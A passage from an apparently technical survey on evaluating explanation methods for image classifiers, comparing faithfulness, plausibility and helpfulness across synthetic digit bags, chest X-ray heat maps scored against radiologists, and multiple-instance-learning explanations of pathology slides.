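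Baer and colleagues gave every group some explanation, so they can't tell whether the inaccurate ones misled people or just didn't help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports evidence on this from image classifiers. Participants trained on five examples and then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images. One group trained with explanations, another without any, and a third with maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the image and contained no information about the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the answers, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

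### Agreement, helpfulness and faithfulness

Studies of explanations measure different things, and a result about one can easily be presented as evidence of another. *Agreement with human annotation* is how closely an explanation matches what people marked as relevant. *Helpfulness* is how much better people do a task with the explanation, such as predicting the model's answer or noticing a fault. *Faithfulness* depends only on the model, so researchers can measure it without asking anyone.

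The three can differ widely on the two-digit images. For example, a model might read only the right digit, while people mark the left digit because it determines the label.

| Explanation | Agrees with people's markings | Faithful | Helps people predict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the left digit | yes | no | only when the digits match |
| Marks the right digit | no | yes | yes |
| Lists every weight in the network | cannot be compared | yes | no |

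If the digits match in nine out of ten test images, people who trust the first explanation will predict the model's answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the explanation will look very helpful in a study using these images. If the cue is reversed, they will be right only 10 per cent of the time. User studies therefore need reversed cues as much as tests of models do, because without them an unfaithful explanation can look helpful.

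Annotation is the easiest standard to apply because researchers can reuse existing outlines and boxes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanations for language models, treats agreement with annotations as a measure of plausibility, as DFKI does. DFKI adds that a model may have valid reasons that the annotators did not think of. Outlines drawn by radiologists may likewise leave out valid reasons.

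People also disagree with one another. For *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked the relevant words in text examples, and all four marked the same three examples from each dataset. Agreement was high on one dataset, moderate on two and generally low on the rest. Where agreement is low, an explanation that perfectly matches one person's marks would match another's poorly, so its score depends on who did the marking.

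Some user studies measure none of the three directly. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw a heat map beside a masked photograph and tried to name the object. This tests whether the map reveals enough of the object to recognise it. If a classifier identified cows by the grass, a map that showed the whole cow would do better on this test than one that correctly highlighted the grass. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether the maps contained enough information to understand a decision and whether the students trusted the classification. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings reveal little about what people have understood, particularly when the explanation is inaccurate.

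### The case for plausibility

*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) repeats a warning that rewarding plausible explanations might encourage deception. But it would be a mistake to ignore people altogether, because even a faithful explanation is useless to them if nobody can read it. When Baer and colleagues asked participants for the AI's rule, 23 described only the highlighting and not the curve underneath. Six of them had received perfectly accurate explanations, so greater accuracy could not have helped them, but guidance on how to read the explanations might have.

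An explanation can look right because it is easy to read or because it matches what a person already believes. Only ease of reading is always desirable. For the model that relies on the right digit, for example, the best map is easy to read but surprises people.

Researchers can test readability separately. In *SketchXplain* (2026), participants saw visual explanations of a facial-expression classifier for at most a sixth of a second and named the expression each one conveyed. The paper distinguishes this test of communication from asking people to predict what the AI will do. People could quickly read a sketch that misrepresents the classifier, so this kind of test is most useful for choosing how to present an explanation that has already passed a faithfulness test.

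## Medical images marked by experts

Most people who judged explanations in those studies had no special knowledge of the images. Radiologists and pathologists can mark the diseased region in medical images, so we can check whether results from artificial images also hold for real ones.

### From digit bags to colon tissue

The closest real counterpart to the digit bags is a set of 100 microscope images of colon tissue, some healthy and some cancerous. Zhang and colleagues treat each image as a bag whose instances are patches of 27 by 27 pixels, one for each marked cell. Each of the 22,444 cells is labeled as epithelial (the type that lines the colon) or not. A bag is positive if it contains at least one epithelial cell.

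The table compares the AUC-PR for finding the positive instances with the earlier results on digits.

| Method | Digit bags | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net, max pooling | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Attention pooling | 0.776 | 0.536 |
| KSA-MIL | 0.845 | 0.578 |
| MIVAE | 0.921 | 0.747 |
| CausalMIL | 0.981 | 0.878 |

The methods rank in the same order as on the digits, which is encouraging for anyone who uses digits to choose a method. The raw scores are harder to compare because chance differs. A random ranking scored about 0.05 on the digits, but it would score about 0.33 here if a third of the cells were epithelial. Max pooling's 0.491 would then be much less impressive than the same score on the digits.

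CausalMIL's lead over MIVAE grew from 0.060 on the digits to 0.131 on the cell images. This fits CausalMIL's theory, since all the cells in an image went through the same staining process, while the digits in a bag share nothing similar. But MIVAE scored 0.921 on the digits, so CausalMIL could have led by at most 0.079 there.

The images are real, but the labelling rule is still artificial. Healthy colon tissue also contains epithelial cells, so a positive label isn't a diagnosis of cancer. The bag labels also follow exactly from the cell labels, as they do with digits. So the result shows that the ranking stayed the same when the images changed, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for the kind of label doctors use.

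### Heat maps against radiologists

Chest X-rays are a harder test because the labels are medical findings and many of the marked regions have no sharp border. Researchers tested seven attribution methods on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, using networks that predict findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They scored the resulting maps for ten findings.

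Two radiologists outlined the findings on the 668 X-rays in the test set, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference was the human benchmark. This design is sensible because it shows how well a heat map could be expected to do when experts disagree.

The researchers used a threshold to convert each map into a region and computed its IoU. They also computed a hit rate, which is the same measure as the pointing game. Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24 per cent below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29 per cent below. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76 per cent lower. Small or irregular findings were the hardest to locate, partly because Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid was stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels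 wide. Each cell therefore covered about 140 pixels in each direction.

This ranking contradicts the one from CLEVR-XAI, where LRP did best and Grad-CAM was among the worst. Unlike the networks in CLEVR-XAI, these X-ray networks don't have to answer a question about one object among several, so a ranking from one synthetic benchmark may be of little use in predicting how methods rank on a medical task with a different structure.

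Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its score was 128 per cent higher. Since IoU can't exceed 1, the radiologists must have averaged below 0.44. Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than theirs for any finding, so its advantage seems to come from the uncertain borders of the region rather than from locating the disease more accurately.

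For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on the device only about 36 per cent of the time. Uncertain borders can't explain this, because radiologists correctly located these devices more than 90 per cent of the time. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, so either the map was wrong or the network was using something other than the device. The researchers conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which from a poor localisation score.

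### Why an outline is not a model ground truth

An expert's outline is ground truth only about the data. It marks where the expert sees the disease, but a model can reach the correct diagnosis from something else. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 scans, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

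Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains will recognise patients already being treated and miss those who still need a diagnosis. If the drain also passes through the outlined area, a faithful map of this model will score a hit, and we will wrongly conclude that the model found the collapsed lung.

Other shortcuts lie far from the disease and are easier to catch. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) describes hospital tokens, which are marks on the X-ray that a model can use as cues. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a region computed from the lungs and heart contained on average 99.0 per cent of the pixels that radiologists had outlined on CheXpert images. For boxes drawn on two other collections, the figures were 98.0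 and 96.3 per cent. If a map puts most of its attribution outside this region, it is almost certainly not marking what a radiologist would mark, but a map that stays inside the region could still be marking a shortcut such as a drain.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested models by covering parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. Models trained on full images still did well when the clinically relevant region was hidden, and did better than when they saw only that region. A map that perfectly matched the expert's outline would therefore have left out information these models could use.

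The test doesn't show how much the models rely on that information when the whole image is visible. Hiding the lungs along their border leaves their shape visible, and an image showing only the lungs is unlike the training data. Information outside an outline isn't always a shortcut, since a large lung collapse can push the heart to one side.

The way researchers cover a region can also change which explanation looks best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, the ranking of methods depended on what replaced the hidden pixels and on whether the test used deletion or insertion. When the replacement had a fixed intensity, the methods did about as well as random masking, probably because the altered images were unfamiliar to the model.

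### Dropping patches from a slide

Tests on pathology images can avoid much of this problem. A whole-slide image is a scan of a tissue sample, so large that researchers usually cut it into thousands of patches and treat them as a bag. As with the digit bags, removing a patch leaves a valid input, and the test needs no expert markings.

Chraki and colleagues removed patches in order of importance from slides the model had classified correctly and recorded how its confidence changed. Confidence fell smoothly with CAR-MIL but not with ordinary attention, which suggests that the attention weights ranked some patches wrongly. However, the two curves come from different models. A smooth fall is also a fairly weak standard, since removing patches at random can produce one, and how early confidence falls is more informative.

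Chraki and colleagues checked the attention weights on digit bags and on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides on which experts have outlined the tumours. On these slides, ordinary attention had a patch AUC-PR of 93.2 out of 100, and the two versions of CAR-MIL had 94.8 and 91.7, so the method made little difference. Tumour outlines also can't test CAR-MIL's main advantage on the digits, which was finding evidence *against* a label. For such evidence on real slides, the paper offers only example maps and correlations between the two sets of weights.

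The digit results also did not predict the worst performer. TransMIL, a transformer, found supporting digits about as well as ordinary attention, scoring about 82 on both tasks. On CAMELYON16, it classified slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9, but its patch AUC-PR was only 28.2. The additive model's image scores were worse than those of ordinary attention on both digit tasks, but it matched ordinary attention on the tumours, with 93.4. The stable ranking on colon tissue therefore does not generalise.

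### The smallest set that is enough

Another approach is to ask how few patches a model needs. Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, add a component that scores each patch, and train the model to be confident from the selected patches alone and *not* to favour the correct label from the rest. They then reveal patches from the highest score down and record the smallest number K at which the probability p of the correct label reaches 90 per cent:

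minimal sufficient K = min{K : p(K) ≥ 0.9}

The average was 8.2 patches out of about 6,000, or 0.14 per cent of a slide, for distinguishing two types of lung cancer. It was 16.0 patches for breast cancer and 7.2 for prostate cancer.

These numbers are hard to judge without a comparison. Jung and colleagues say the measure is undefined for ordinary MIL models because they have no explicit selector. This seems too strict, since any ranking of patches, including one by attention weight, would give a value of K.

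When the selected patches were removed, the model's probability for the correct label fell to almost zero. The model was trained to produce this drop, so it doesn't mean that the rest of the slide lacks tumour. If 500 patches show cancer and the model selects 8, a pathologist could still make the diagnosis from the other 492.

Jung and colleagues didn't score the selected patches against expert markings or test the measure on data with a known answer. They describe the selected areas on two example slides as relevant tumour, which is evidence only that the selections are plausible.

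### When several sets are enough

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, measure both the sufficiency and the necessity of a set of patches. The set is *sufficient* if the model's output stays about the same when we keep only those patches, and *necessary* if the output changes substantially when we remove them. They add a third condition, *recoverability*. Their method gives each patch a weight between 0 and 1 during training, then turns these weights into a definite list of patches for the final explanation. The explanation is recoverable if the model gives about the same output for the weighted slide as for the list.

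The table shows how the score for the task changed on average across nine datasets.

| Patches | Keep only these | Remove these |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Selected by GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

According to the 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, one strength of attention is that it highlights the patches driving the decision. The second row only partly supports this, because removing the highlighted patches hardly affected the result.

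However, this may not be a fault of attention, because a low score for necessity doesn't by itself show that an explanation is wrong. On BRACS, a set of breast tissue slides, Li and Su searched for groups of eight patches that preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. About 73 per cent of slides had at least two such groups with no patches in common. For these slides, as with the OR rule for two digits, removing one group may change little even if the model uses both.

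GCE-MIL's much better results also come from a different model, because Li and Su train the classifier and the selector together. The exact size of its advantage is uncertain, because elsewhere they report a fall of 0.277 instead of 0.176 for what their definitions suggest is the same measurement. The methods rank in the same order in both places.

The GCE-MIL paper compares the selected evidence with the tumour outlines in CAMELYON16 using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two regions. Adding GCE-MIL to ordinary attention raised the score from 0.421 to 0.547, so agreement with the experts improved. However, the method favours patches that match written descriptions such as "mitotic activity" and "necrosis", so some of the agreement may reflect what pathologists expect to see rather than what the classifier would otherwise have used.

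Dice also conflicts with the aim of finding a small sufficient set. If a tumour covers 200 patches and a model needs only 8 of them, a map that marks exactly those 8 has a Dice score of 2 × 8 / 208, or 0.08. Without GCE-MIL, for example, TransMIL had the lowest Dice score of the six models tested, 0.103. But it had the highest score on a measure that counts how many tumours a model finds at a given number of false alarms, where one high-scoring patch is enough to find a tumour. Its poor AUC-PR in Chraki and colleagues' experiment may have the same cause.

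### Testing a region chosen after seeing the data

A patch with high attention may look abnormal simply because the model picked it from thousands. If we choose the strangest of 20 independent healthy patches and test it at the 5 per cent level as though we had chosen it in advance, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, correct for this. For each patch with attention above a threshold, they find the most similar patches from healthy slides and choose a central one as the reference. The test statistic T is the distance between the patch and its reference, adjusted for noise. They compare the observed distance t only with cases in which the same selection would have occurred:

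p = P(T ≥ t | attention above the threshold, same reference chosen)

The full calculation also holds fixed the direction of the difference between the two patches and everything unrelated to that difference.

They checked the false-alarm rate on artificial data and on noisy MNIST digits, where they knew whether the two underlying signals were the same. The rate stayed close to the intended 5 per cent. An uncorrected test gave far too many false alarms on the artificial data when the attention threshold was very strict. With a looser threshold it gave too few, because choosing a similar reference makes the distance small.

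On CAMELYON16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 3.7 per cent of the high-attention patches on healthy slides and 57.0 per cent of those on tumour slides. The experiment covered only nine tumour slides, all from one hospital and all with large tumours. Hashimoto and colleagues used the expert outlines only for display, so we can't tell from the result how many of the significant patches contained tumour.

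More importantly, the test measures only whether a patch differs from healthy tissue, so a tissue fold or pen mark could be highly significant even if the prediction doesn't depend on it. The test is useful for rejecting regions that look unusual but don't differ significantly from healthy tissue, but we still need to remove a patch to learn whether the model uses it.

### What the digits leave out

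In a digit bag, the cause is a few whole images, but in medicine it can be spread across a slide. Chraki and colleagues' results suggest how much the spread varies between tasks. On CAMELYON16, a model that averages all the patches had an AUC of 62.5, compared with 98.3 for one that uses max pooling, as we would expect when the tumour fills a small part of the slide. For predicting a mutation in the TP53 gene from lung cancer slides, the two models had AUCs of 74.5 and 76.0. If the signs of the mutation are diffuse, no small set of patches is the right answer, so nobody can outline one for a benchmark.

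Redundancy is easier to imitate, since a bag can contain several 9s. A fair score should then accept any set that is enough to determine the label, as one of the FunnyBirds scores does, instead of requiring every 9.

Uncertain labels limit the score that even a perfect explanation can get. CheXpert's training labels include "uncertain", and the radiologists' low agreement on consolidation shows that outlines can be just as doubtful. Even on CAMELYON16, researchers have to decide what counts as a tumour patch. Li and Su count any patch with at least 1 per cent of its area inside an outline, so a patch that is 99 per cent healthy can be labelled positive.

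Most of these pathology models don't learn directly from pixels. They learn from lists of numbers, one for each patch, produced by a frozen encoder that was trained earlier on other images. On BRACS, replacing an encoder trained on everyday photographs with one trained on pathology slides raised the F1 score of ordinary attention from 0.581 to 0.728, while the gain from adding GCE-MIL fell from 0.071 to 0.036. A result from one encoder may therefore not hold for another.

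The encoder can pass on information about the stain or the scanner as well as the shape of the cells. Removing a patch removes all of this together, so none of the four pathology tests can show whether the model responded to the tumour or to the colour of the stain. Restaining the same tissue, or scanning the same slide on two machines, would change one of these factors without changing the disease.
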